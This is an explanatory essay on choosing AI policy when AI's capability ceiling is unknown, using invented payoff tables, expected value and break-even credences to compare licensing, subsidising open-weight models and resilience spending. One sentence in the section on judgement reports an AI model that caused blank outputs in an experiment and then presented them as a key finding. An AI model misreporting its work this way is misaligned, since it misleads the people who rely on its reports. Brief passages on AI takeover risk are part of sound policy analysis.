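# How to choose an AI policy when unknown capability limits decide whether it helps or harms

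## Why the same AI policy can help in one future and harm in another

Governments have to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing how capable it will become. For many rules this matters little. A duty to report serious AI incidents, for example, is useful whether or not the technology stalls next year. Other rules do good if progress levels off and harm if it continues, or the reverse. Choosing such a rule is a problem of decision-making under uncertainty. Decision theorists have several methods for this, which do not always give the same answer.

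The most important unknown is the **capability ceiling**, the level at which AI capability stops rising, either permanently or for a long period. A long plateau counts as a ceiling because a law that takes effect now does most of its good or harm within a few decades, and in that time a long plateau looks the same as a permanent one.

Possible futures range from a **bounded world**, where AI stays uneven and levels off without far exceeding the best human experts across the board, to an **unbounded world**, where AI far exceeds humans at nearly everything and becomes what many writers call a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) make nearly the same distinction in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Their superintelligence far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. Their "bounded and jagged" AI runs into limits, at least for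 a while, and may be superb at mathematics or code while struggling with judgement, creativity or some physical work. They warn that a policy that makes sense in one scenario may be counterproductive in another. An action has a **sign reversal** when its net effect is good in one world and bad in the other.

### What "bounded" can still mean

As of December 2026, a bounded world can no longer be one in which AI stays below human experts, at least in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just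 solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several separate checking programs had found every step valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

AI may still be limited in the range of work it can do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, matching or beating the professional on 15.8% of projects. A system with that score is far from exceeding humans at nearly everything, though Anthropic has released newer models since.

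Judgement is another possible limit on what AI can do. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own working week and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average, and that every piece of work would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), covered six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, and none met the employee standard.

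*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar case from the user's side. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them on its own.

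The last possible limit is on how much AI can change society, even if its capabilities keep rising. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades while remaining under human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but expect power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, to stay limited. Firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly, and much useful knowledge comes only from experiments on people and organisations, which no society will let anyone run at unlimited speed. They draw a parallel with the electric dynamo, which barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully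 outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. For someone choosing a policy, this future belongs with the bounded world, because whether a rule helps or harms depends on AI's effects on society, not on its test scores.

*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes three camps in the policy debate, which respectively regard AI as largely a mirage, a normal technology, and an autonomous power in the making. The first two camps both expect a bounded world, but for quite different reasons.

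None of these measurements shows that a ceiling exists, because they record gaps that are still changing. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when the test came out. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. An AI on its way to exceeding humans at nearly everything would also be brilliant at some work and poor at other work for a time, so today's unevenness fits either future. The Riemann proof is likewise inconclusive evidence against a ceiling, because it rules out only one version of the bounded world. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related complaint in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had sent new readers to their essay. They asked how good the evidence behind somebody's view of where AI is heading could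 have been if one product update can change that view.

### The clearest published case of a reversal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that **nonproliferation**, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, can help or harm depending on how capable AI becomes. They count export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models as nonproliferation. These measures might help contain a superintelligence, they write, but they worsen the risks of ordinary AI by concentrating the market. Fostering open models helps society govern ordinary AI but risks releasing a superintelligence that nobody controls.

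Restricting advanced AI to a few companies can help or harm, depending on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the AI system itself, the restriction helps because a government can watch five companies but not fifty thousand. If it comes from people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, undermining democracy or commercial exploitation, concentrating AI in so few hands is a large part of the problem. Competition falls. Thousands of applications rely on the same few models, so one flaw exposes them all, much as worms once spread through near-identical Windows machines. Only staff at a few firms have the deep access that safety research needs, and a defender who wants a capable model to find security flaws in a hospital's software may be unable to get one.

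Licensing open models and subsidising them are both safety policies. Their supporters may be equally worried about AI and equally cautious, but they are guarding against different risks, and each policy increases the risk that the other is meant to reduce.

This essay is an imperfect example of a policy that helps in one future and harms in another. Narayanan and Kapoor grant only that nonproliferation *might* help against a superintelligence, and they doubt even that. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that training costs keep falling, and that a society that relies on keeping AI scarce will be brittle if someone steals or leaks a model. In their view, most such measures worsen AI risks in the long run. On that reading, nonproliferation does harm in both futures and there is no dilemma. The dilemma arises only for people who give the containment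 argument more credit than they do, as many do. Sullivan and Feldman, for example, would have Washington protect frontier models against theft where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, but they give more weight to adoption and to spreading the technology in a bounded future.

### An invented example: a rule on open-weight models

Methods for choosing a policy are easier to compare on a single case, so suppose a government must decide what to do about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together encode what it can do. If a company keeps the weights private, customers use the model through the company's servers, and the company can refuse a user or withdraw the product. An **open-weight** model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the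 company cannot take it back.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Without a rule, whatever the leading companies' models can do in cybersecurity may therefore be free to download within a year.

The government has three options besides doing nothing.

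| Option | What the government does | Bounded world | Unbounded world |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | Requires a licence to release an open-weight model | −20 | +60 |
| OPEN | Protects and funds open release | +20 | −80 |
| RESILIENCE | Funds defences, monitoring and incident reporting | +10 | +10 |
| Do nothing | Leaves things as they are | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, not estimated from any study. Each gives the net good or harm to society compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units. They stay fixed so that only the method of choosing changes. Anyone who thinks −80 is far too pessimistic, or who shares the doubt that licences would contain anything, can substitute other figures and apply the same methods.

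The signs do follow the published argument. RESTRICT costs 20 in the bounded world because it concentrates the market and keeps useful tools from people who would do good with them, and it gains 60 in the unbounded world because it keeps dangerous systems among a few holders whom the state can watch. OPEN has the opposite signs. RESILIENCE does a modest amount of good either way and is the best choice in neither world. (Resilience in general means society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, wherever the harm comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor place open releases under that heading too; the example keeps them apart because open release changes sign between the worlds and the spending on defences does not.)

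With the table in place, two more terms are easy to state. A **credence** is a degree of belief in the form of a probability, and the letter *p* stands for the credence in the unbounded world. Since the example has only two worlds, the credence in the bounded one is 1 − *p*. The **expected value** of an option is the sum of its values in each world, each multiplied by that world's probability:

expected value = (1 − *p*) × value in the bounded world + *p* × value in the unbounded world

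In an expected value, a 10% chance of an outcome counts for a tenth as much as the same outcome would if it were certain. For somebody who thinks the two worlds equally likely, *p* = 0.5 and RESTRICT has an expected value of 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 60 = +20. For somebody with *p* = 0.1, it is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 60 = −12. They agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether the licence is better than nothing. Some people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that nobody is entitled to a figure for *p*.

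### Uncertainty about size and uncertainty about sign

The effects of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it. Uncertainty about how large a policy's effect will be calls for a different response than uncertainty about whether the policy will help or harm.

Uncertainty about size means that officials might expect the RESILIENCE programme to be worth 10 and find that it is worth 2, or 40. They would then have spent too much or too little, and might regret not using the money elsewhere. But the programme would still have done some good, and they could adjust the budget if they learned its true value.

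RESTRICT could help or harm, so strengthening it or enforcing it better can backfire. Assume for simplicity that its effects are proportional to its strength. Doubling the strength of the licence regime then yields −40 in the bounded world and +120 in the unbounded one. A supporter who is sure the world is unbounded will push for a stronger regime, which increases the harm if they are wrong. Better enforcement also increases the harm in the bounded world, where a licensing office that stops every unapproved release does more damage than one that lets half of them through.

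A compromise is no better. A half-strength licence gives −10 in one future and +30 in the other, which is the same gamble with smaller stakes. This is one way to understand why Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise, policymakers' natural instinct, is unlikely to work on nonproliferation.

Sign uncertainty can also lead well-meaning people to work against one another. If two charities disagree about *p*, one may fund RESTRICT and the other OPEN, and a good part of each one's money then goes on undoing the other's work. By contrast, charities that disagree only about how much good a vaccine programme does will still both be funding vaccines.

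RESTRICT and OPEN are hard choices because each would do a lot of good in one world and a lot of harm in the other. The change of sign alone doesn't make them hard. An action worth +100 in one world and −1 in the other also changes sign, but few people would worry about taking it.

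## Setting out the worlds, the options and what each would yield

The table for the open-weight rule came ready-made. In a real case, somebody has to build the table by deciding which futures get a column, which actions get a row and what number goes in each cell. Those decisions can determine which policy comes out best, even before anyone applies a decision method.

### Choosing the worlds

An unknown needs its own columns if learning the answer could change which option is best. The capability ceiling meets this condition, and other unknowns often do too. Officials drafting an open-weight rule also don't know next year's electricity price, but they can leave it out because no plausible price would make a good licence bad.

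Sullivan and Feldman apply the idea to American AI strategy. (Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025.) They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for an extended period, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or spending on adoption and expecting to imitate later. Each question has two answers, which makes eight worlds. The last column below gives their view of export controls on advanced chips. A dash means they give no verdict for that world.

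| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States faces | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A struggle to get there first | Tighten to the limit of what is enforceable |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A lead with no rival near | – |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread to everyone | Useful for buying time, or useless |
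| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead | – |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race | Valuable, if they don't hinder sales abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead | – |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its systems first | Less benefit, and possibly harm |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest like the one over 5G | – |

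Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Four options across eight worlds require 32 numbers, and a fourth question would raise that to 64. Sullivan and Feldman accept that their list is incomplete and expect to revise it. If superintelligence became clearly achievable, they would drop the bounded worlds and might ask whether the superintelligence was beneficial or dangerous. The open-weight example leaves that question out, since its single unbounded column covers both beneficial and dangerous superintelligence.

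The table also needs a date. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect the trends behind recent progress to hold, which could bring superintelligence in three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. If those leaders are right, a ten-year licensing law would operate in something like a bounded world for its first years and in an unbounded one for the rest. Its value in the unbounded column would then have to include those early years.

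### One policy across eight worlds

Comparing worlds that differ in a single answer shows which unknown a policy depends on. Worlds 1 and 5 differ only in the capability ceiling. In World 5 the stakes are lower, and Washington has to take care that the controls don't hinder the spread of American systems abroad, but the controls still slow China down and are worth having.

Moving from World 1 to World 3 changes only the ease of copying, and the controls lose much more of their value. How much they lose depends on why copying is easy. If China has built its own alternative to American computing hardware, Sullivan and Feldman consider chip controls essentially useless. If it catches up through theft, new algorithms or training its models to imitate American ones, the controls still gain some time. The World 3 cell for chip controls therefore holds two verdicts, which suggests the column should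 be split.

The controls might do harm only in World 7, where AI is bounded and easy to copy. China could then get round them by quickly replicating American technology, and in some extreme cases the controls might set back America's effort to get its own systems adopted around the world. This shift from help to harm is very tentative, and it requires changing two of World 1's answers. A table that included only the capability ceiling would leave out most of what decides whether the controls work.

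The entries also depend on whose benefit counts. Before drawing their matrix, Sullivan and Feldman define success as national security, broad prosperity and democratic values for the United States and its allies. A Chinese official could agree with every prediction in the matrix and still rate export controls the opposite way. The numbers in the open-weight example measure benefit and harm to society as a whole.

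### Listing the options

Doing nothing needs its own row because its consequences differ between worlds. In World 4, for example, Sullivan and Feldman find a somewhat stronger case for the United States to hold back from a major push towards superintelligence, since China isn't racing and restraint might keep the technology from reaching everyone. But China might be racing in secret, or someone else might pull ahead.

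Delay is a separate option from doing nothing, because a government that delays plans to decide later with better evidence. That makes sense only if the evidence will come. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask of any proposal whether evidence for or against a risk will probably arrive before the harm or benefit is locked in, and whether anyone can collect it faster.

Delaying some options also does more harm than delaying others. A government that puts off OPEN for two years loses two years of benefits but can still adopt it afterwards. If it puts off RESTRICT, developers may publish powerful models in the meantime, and licensing introduced later cannot recall them.

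Each option has to be specific enough for its value to be estimated. "Tighten export controls" could mean adding one chip to a list or policing the entire semiconductor supply chain. RESTRICT is similarly vague because it does not specify whose models need the licence.

### Filling in a cell

RESTRICT yields +60 in the unbounded world because it keeps dangerous systems among a few holders. How long it could do so depends partly on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which several groups have measured.

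Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight model's lag by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla, which argues for open models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

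In cybersecurity the lag seems to be somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies the leading open model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart give its score on Epoch's cybersecurity index as 160, just below the 162 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April. By October the top closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly earlier models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

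A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Yet in July the British and American government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had found it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

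These measurements show that RESTRICT has limited value if the government is American and its licence binds only American developers. On 3 December, even the strictest such licence would have kept Ergo off the internet but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better, free to download, so defenders would have gained no extra time. For RESTRICT to yield anything like +60, the licence would have to bind foreign developers too, through an international agreement or some other means.

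An official who expects a domestic licence and nothing more might therefore write +10 in that cell. The −20 in the bounded world would hardly change, because the licence would burden American developers and their users just as much whether or not it contained anything. A leaky restriction loses most of its benefit and keeps most of its cost. (The example keeps its +60 from here on, on the assumption that the licence binds everyone who matters.)

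However, AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. An effective licence would lengthen that time, and even a few extra months could greatly help a hospital or a power company that used them. The lag might also grow without a licence. AISI does not know whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, against about 10% to China.

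Today's lag is also a fair guide to a bounded world, which would look much like the present, but a worse guide to an unbounded one. In an unbounded world, AI might start to improve itself, and some people argue that the leader's advantage would then grow until nobody could catch up. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as the extreme case of "hard to copy" and don't assume it. If it happened, a three-month lag could be decisive, and nobody could have learned that from measurements made in 2026.

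### Two worlds where there is a scale

Capability could level off anywhere between the bounded and the unbounded world. Let *x* be the position where it does, from 0 for the bounded world to 1 for the unbounded one. (Unlike *p*, *x* is not a probability. It measures how capable AI turns out to be.) If each option's value changes evenly along the scale, then:

RESTRICT = −20 + 80*x*

OPEN = 20 − 100*x*

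RESILIENCE = 10

RESTRICT yields a loss below *x* = 0.25 and a gain above it. At *x* = 0.4 the formula gives a gain of 12, but an official who expects that value might call the world bounded, since it is nearer that end, and wrongly read off a loss of 20.

The scale also changes the ranking. RESILIENCE was not the best choice in either of the two original worlds, but it is the best option from *x* = 0.1 to *x* = 0.375, more than a quarter of the scale. RESTRICT and OPEN both do harm between 0.2 and 0.25, which the two-column table doesn't show.

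The straight lines are an assumption too. If open models become dangerous suddenly, say when they can guide a novice through making a pathogen, RESTRICT's value would jump at that point. Two worlds would then describe the situation well enough, as long as the analyst drew the boundary at the jump and not halfway up.

Expert opinion divides into two groups on some questions but not others. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), more than 350 experts used sliders from 0 to 100 to describe the world in 2035. On whether the ability to build frontier AI would be concentrated or widespread, they split 46% to 54%, and only 10% chose a position between 40 and 60, so sorting the answers into two categories would lose little information. On how coherent AI governance would be, the answers clustered around 30, so a line drawn at 50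 would put more than 80% of the experts in one category and hide the differences between them. The survey measured beliefs, and the outcome could fall in the middle even where most experts expect one of two extremes.

### Copying mistaken for capability

People who argue about the ceiling may be disagreeing about how easy AI is to copy. In the open-weight example, the unbounded column assumes that a licence can contain a dangerous system. That is plausible in a world like Sullivan and Feldman's World 1. In World 3, where superintelligence is also real but easy to copy, they think the task is "less about containment and more about resilience". Two officials who are both certain of superintelligence could therefore still disagree about RESTRICT, because they disagree about how easy it is to copy.

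OPEN also depends on how easily AI can be copied. If AI is bounded and easy to copy and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman suggest that it may be better to open-source or widely license safe versions of important systems, because secrecy would achieve little. If AI is bounded but hard to copy and China is holding back, they would share access with partners but keep critical elements at home.

An analyst can check whether a second unknown matters by holding the capability limit fixed and changing only the answer to the other question. If a policy switches between helping and harming, or the ranking of policies changes, the table needs columns for both unknowns. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether a proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor. For example, someone who wants a licence requirement because terrorists might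 use a model has a worry that applies even if AI capabilities are limited.

### Policies that change which world arrives

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the government has some influence over which world it faces, though the discussion so far has treated the worlds as outside its control. Tighter export controls make catching up harder, and China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up is. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 65% of the experts said that a major open-source release at the frontier would push capabilities towards wider diffusion.

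Giving each option its own probabilities requires more information than the example table contains. The table's figures compare each option with doing nothing *in the same world*, so they leave out whether one world is better than the other to begin with. Suppose that doing nothing leaves society at 100 in the bounded world and at 0 in the unbounded one, and that *p* is 0.1. The expected value of doing nothing is 90. OPEN yields 120 or −80, for an expected value of 100, which is 10 better. Now suppose that OPEN also speeds up research and raises *p* to 0.3. Its expected value drops to 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × (−80) = 60, which is 30 worse than doing nothing. Putting the new *p* into the original table would have given a loss of only 10, because that table omits the harm of making the worse world more likely.

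### The choice of baseline

The zeros in the "do nothing" row record a choice of starting point. Suppose the government already has the licence and is deciding whether to repeal it. Keeping RESTRICT is now the option that changes nothing, and every other figure has to be measured from there:

| Option | Bounded world | Unbounded world |
|---|---|---|
| Keep RESTRICT | 0 | 0 |
| Repeal it and do nothing more | +20 | −60 |
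| Repeal it and adopt OPEN | +40 | −140 |
| Repeal it and adopt RESILIENCE | +30 | −50 |

The outcomes haven't changed, but RESILIENCE, which did good in both worlds in the first table, now has a sign reversal, and RESTRICT no longer has one. Whether a policy "could backfire" therefore depends on the baseline as well as the policy, and whoever chooses the baseline decides which side has to answer that objection. Expected values keep the same order in both tables because every figure in a column has moved by the same amount. But a rule that looks only at each option's worst outcome would pick RESILIENCE from the first table and RESTRICT from the second.

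In the United States, the first table is closer to the real situation. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so developers can still publish them. The baseline still changes, because every new release adds to what people have already downloaded. OPEN can be credited only with the good that additional open models do, and RESTRICT only with preventing the harm that additional ones would have done. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its weights are already public, so a licence introduced now could not prevent people from using it this way.

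## Weighting each world by its probability

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value. With the figures from the open-weight table, the three policies have these expected values at any credence *p* in the unbounded world:

RESTRICT = (1 − *p*) × (−20) + *p* × 60 = −20 + 80*p*

OPEN = (1 − *p*) × 20 + *p* × (−80) = 20 − 100*p*

RESILIENCE = (1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 10 = 10

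Doing nothing stays at 0. (The formulas match those for the sliding scale *x*, since both blend the two columns in proportion.)

| Credence *p* | RESTRICT | OPEN | RESILIENCE | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −16 | +15 | +10 | OPEN |
| 0.2 | −4 | 0 | +10 | RESILIENCE |
| 0.3 | +4 | −10 | +10 | RESILIENCE |
| 0.5 | +20 | −30 | +10 | RESTRICT |
| 0.9 | +52 | −70 | +10 | RESTRICT |

The **break-even credence** of two options is the value of *p* at which they have equal expected value. It is 0.10 for OPEN and RESILIENCE, and 0.375 for RESILIENCE and RESTRICT. OPEN is therefore best below 0.10, RESILIENCE from 0.10 to 0.375, and RESTRICT above 0.375.

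An official only needs to know which side of a break-even point *p* falls on, not its exact value. An official who wavers between 0.5 and 0.9 can choose RESTRICT. If the range is 0.3 to 0.5, the better choice is uncertain, but a small misjudgement makes little difference, since at *p* = 0.4 RESTRICT is worth 12 and RESILIENCE 10.

The payoffs matter as much as the credence. The official who expected a leaky licence wrote +10 instead of +60 in RESTRICT's unbounded cell. RESTRICT's expected value is then −20 + 30*p*, which reaches 10 only when *p* = 1, so arguing that superintelligence is coming could not persuade this official to choose RESTRICT.

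### When the stakes outweigh the credence

Now suppose that the unbounded world matters ten times as much, so that RESTRICT yields +600 there and OPEN −800, while the other figures stay the same. The expected values become −20 + 620*p* for RESTRICT and 20 − 820*p* for OPEN. RESTRICT is now the best choice whenever *p* is above about 0.05, and OPEN is best only when *p* is below about 0.01. An official with *p* = 0.1, who was indifferent between OPEN and RESILIENCE before, should now choose RESTRICT, which has an expected value of 42, even though the official's beliefs about AI haven't changed.

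If RESTRICT is worth *S* in the unbounded world, it overtakes RESILIENCE at *p* = 30 / (*S* + 20). For *S* = 6,000, that is about half a percent. Someone who can defend a large enough *S* can therefore justify RESTRICT even when *p* is very low, and *S* is usually as much of a guess as *p*.

High stakes also make it worse to be wrong about whether a policy helps or harms. Perhaps the few licence holders would use a superintelligence to seize power, so that RESTRICT would do 600 units of harm in the unbounded world instead of 600 units of good. If the chance of that is 45%, RESTRICT's expected payoff in that world is 0.55 × 600 − 0.45 × 600 = 60. This equals the original payoff, so the break-even credence returns to 0.375.

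### Where a credence about the ceiling comes from

Nobody has observed a ceiling on AI capability, so the evidence is indirect. Part of it comes from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, AI went from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many fields, and the distance from an expert to the greatest genius is shorter. In chess and Go, programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. On the other hand, shortages of computing power and limits of the present methods might start to slow progress only after AI has reached human level.

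A second kind of evidence is the trend in AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to predict the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

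In the example, most of these forecasters' estimates would favour RESTRICT. The break-even credence is 37.5%, and a 35% chance of something happening before 2028 implies a higher chance that it ever happens. These figures are not quite *p*, because AI could beat the experts without ever *far* exceeding them. But Lifland and colleagues also expect China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. If so, a licence would contain less than we assumed in setting the +60 figure. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

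Forecasts like these can change faster than a government can pass a law. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's November estimate.

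Other forecasters have changed their estimates less in response to the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust the forecast dates, but a weaker reason to expect a ceiling on capabilities, because abilities that start lower can still keep rising.

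The main point of *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the distinction between a date and a ceiling. METR measured how far AI is automating AI research. Going from there to outdoing experts in every other field may require things that faster AI research doesn't supply, such as data from those fields. METR's report therefore shouldn't change the mind of somebody who already expected progress to stop before superintelligence. This seems right, and it means that the most striking forecasts of 2026 are weaker evidence about *p* than they appear to be.

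Past accuracy helps somewhat in deciding whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. An official who relied on superforecasters for a low *p* should probably raise it. Still, the test covered the speed of progress during a period when nobody reached a ceiling.

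### Weighting by leverage

Some people think the unbounded world is unlikely but prepare for it anyway because they believe they can do the most good there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sets out a way to check that reasoning by multiplying the probability of a scenario by **leverage**, the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes true. Effort should go where the product is largest. Suppose a charity gives the unbounded world a probability of *p* = 0.3. It can fund a project worth 50 in the unbounded world and nothing in the bounded one, or a project worth 10 in the bounded world and nothing in the unbounded one. The first has an expected value of 0.3 × 50 = 15 and the second 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the charity should prepare for the less likely world.

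Forethought, a research organisation, applies this to three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that work aimed at the earliest date has the most leverage, because few others are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. The impact is therefore

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

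The note gives two sets of rough estimates for the second factor. Each multiplies the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a catastrophic war or a tiny group controlling nearly all the world's resources. The future is about 30% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario under one set, and about 50% more valuable under the other. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

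Experienced researchers who can start at once may well be able to do useful work before 2027. Funders often can't, because there is little time before then to set up organisations and train people, so Forethought suggests they prepare for the 2035 future. Two people who assign the same probabilities can therefore have good reason to prepare for different futures. However, Forethought warns that it could easily have estimated the 2027 future to be more valuable if it had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

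The payoffs in the open-weight table already include leverage. RESTRICT is 140 units better than OPEN in the unbounded world and 40 units worse in the bounded world, so the choice between them matters 3.5 times as much in the unbounded world. Multiplying these differences by the probabilities of the two worlds gives 140*p* and 40 × (1 − *p*), which are equal at *p* = 0.22. OPEN and RESTRICT have equal expected values at the same *p*, because weighting by leverage is equivalent to calculating expected value. If the table already contains the full payoffs, multiplying by leverage again would count it twice.

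Leverage arguments are also easier to misuse when an action helps in one world and harms in another. The charity's first project did nothing in the bounded world, so a wrong guess wasted only the money, but campaigning for RESTRICT does harm if the guess is wrong. The argument "This is where I can make the most difference" is incomplete unless the person making it subtracts that harm.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

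In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses expected value to ask when humanity should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing and disease. The calculation counts only people alive today, and in its simplest form it measures outcomes in expected years of life. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

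The first version allows only two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everybody's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

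(1 − risk of annihilation) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The second version adds the option of waiting. Safety research lowers the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m₁* the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and *s* the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls. Bostrom's solution for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the remaining risk is down to

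(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *s*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, the threshold is about 3%, because even a short wait makes the launch much safer. If it falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer. The longest waits come at rates between these extremes, when safety research is slow but still reduces the risk enough to justify waiting.

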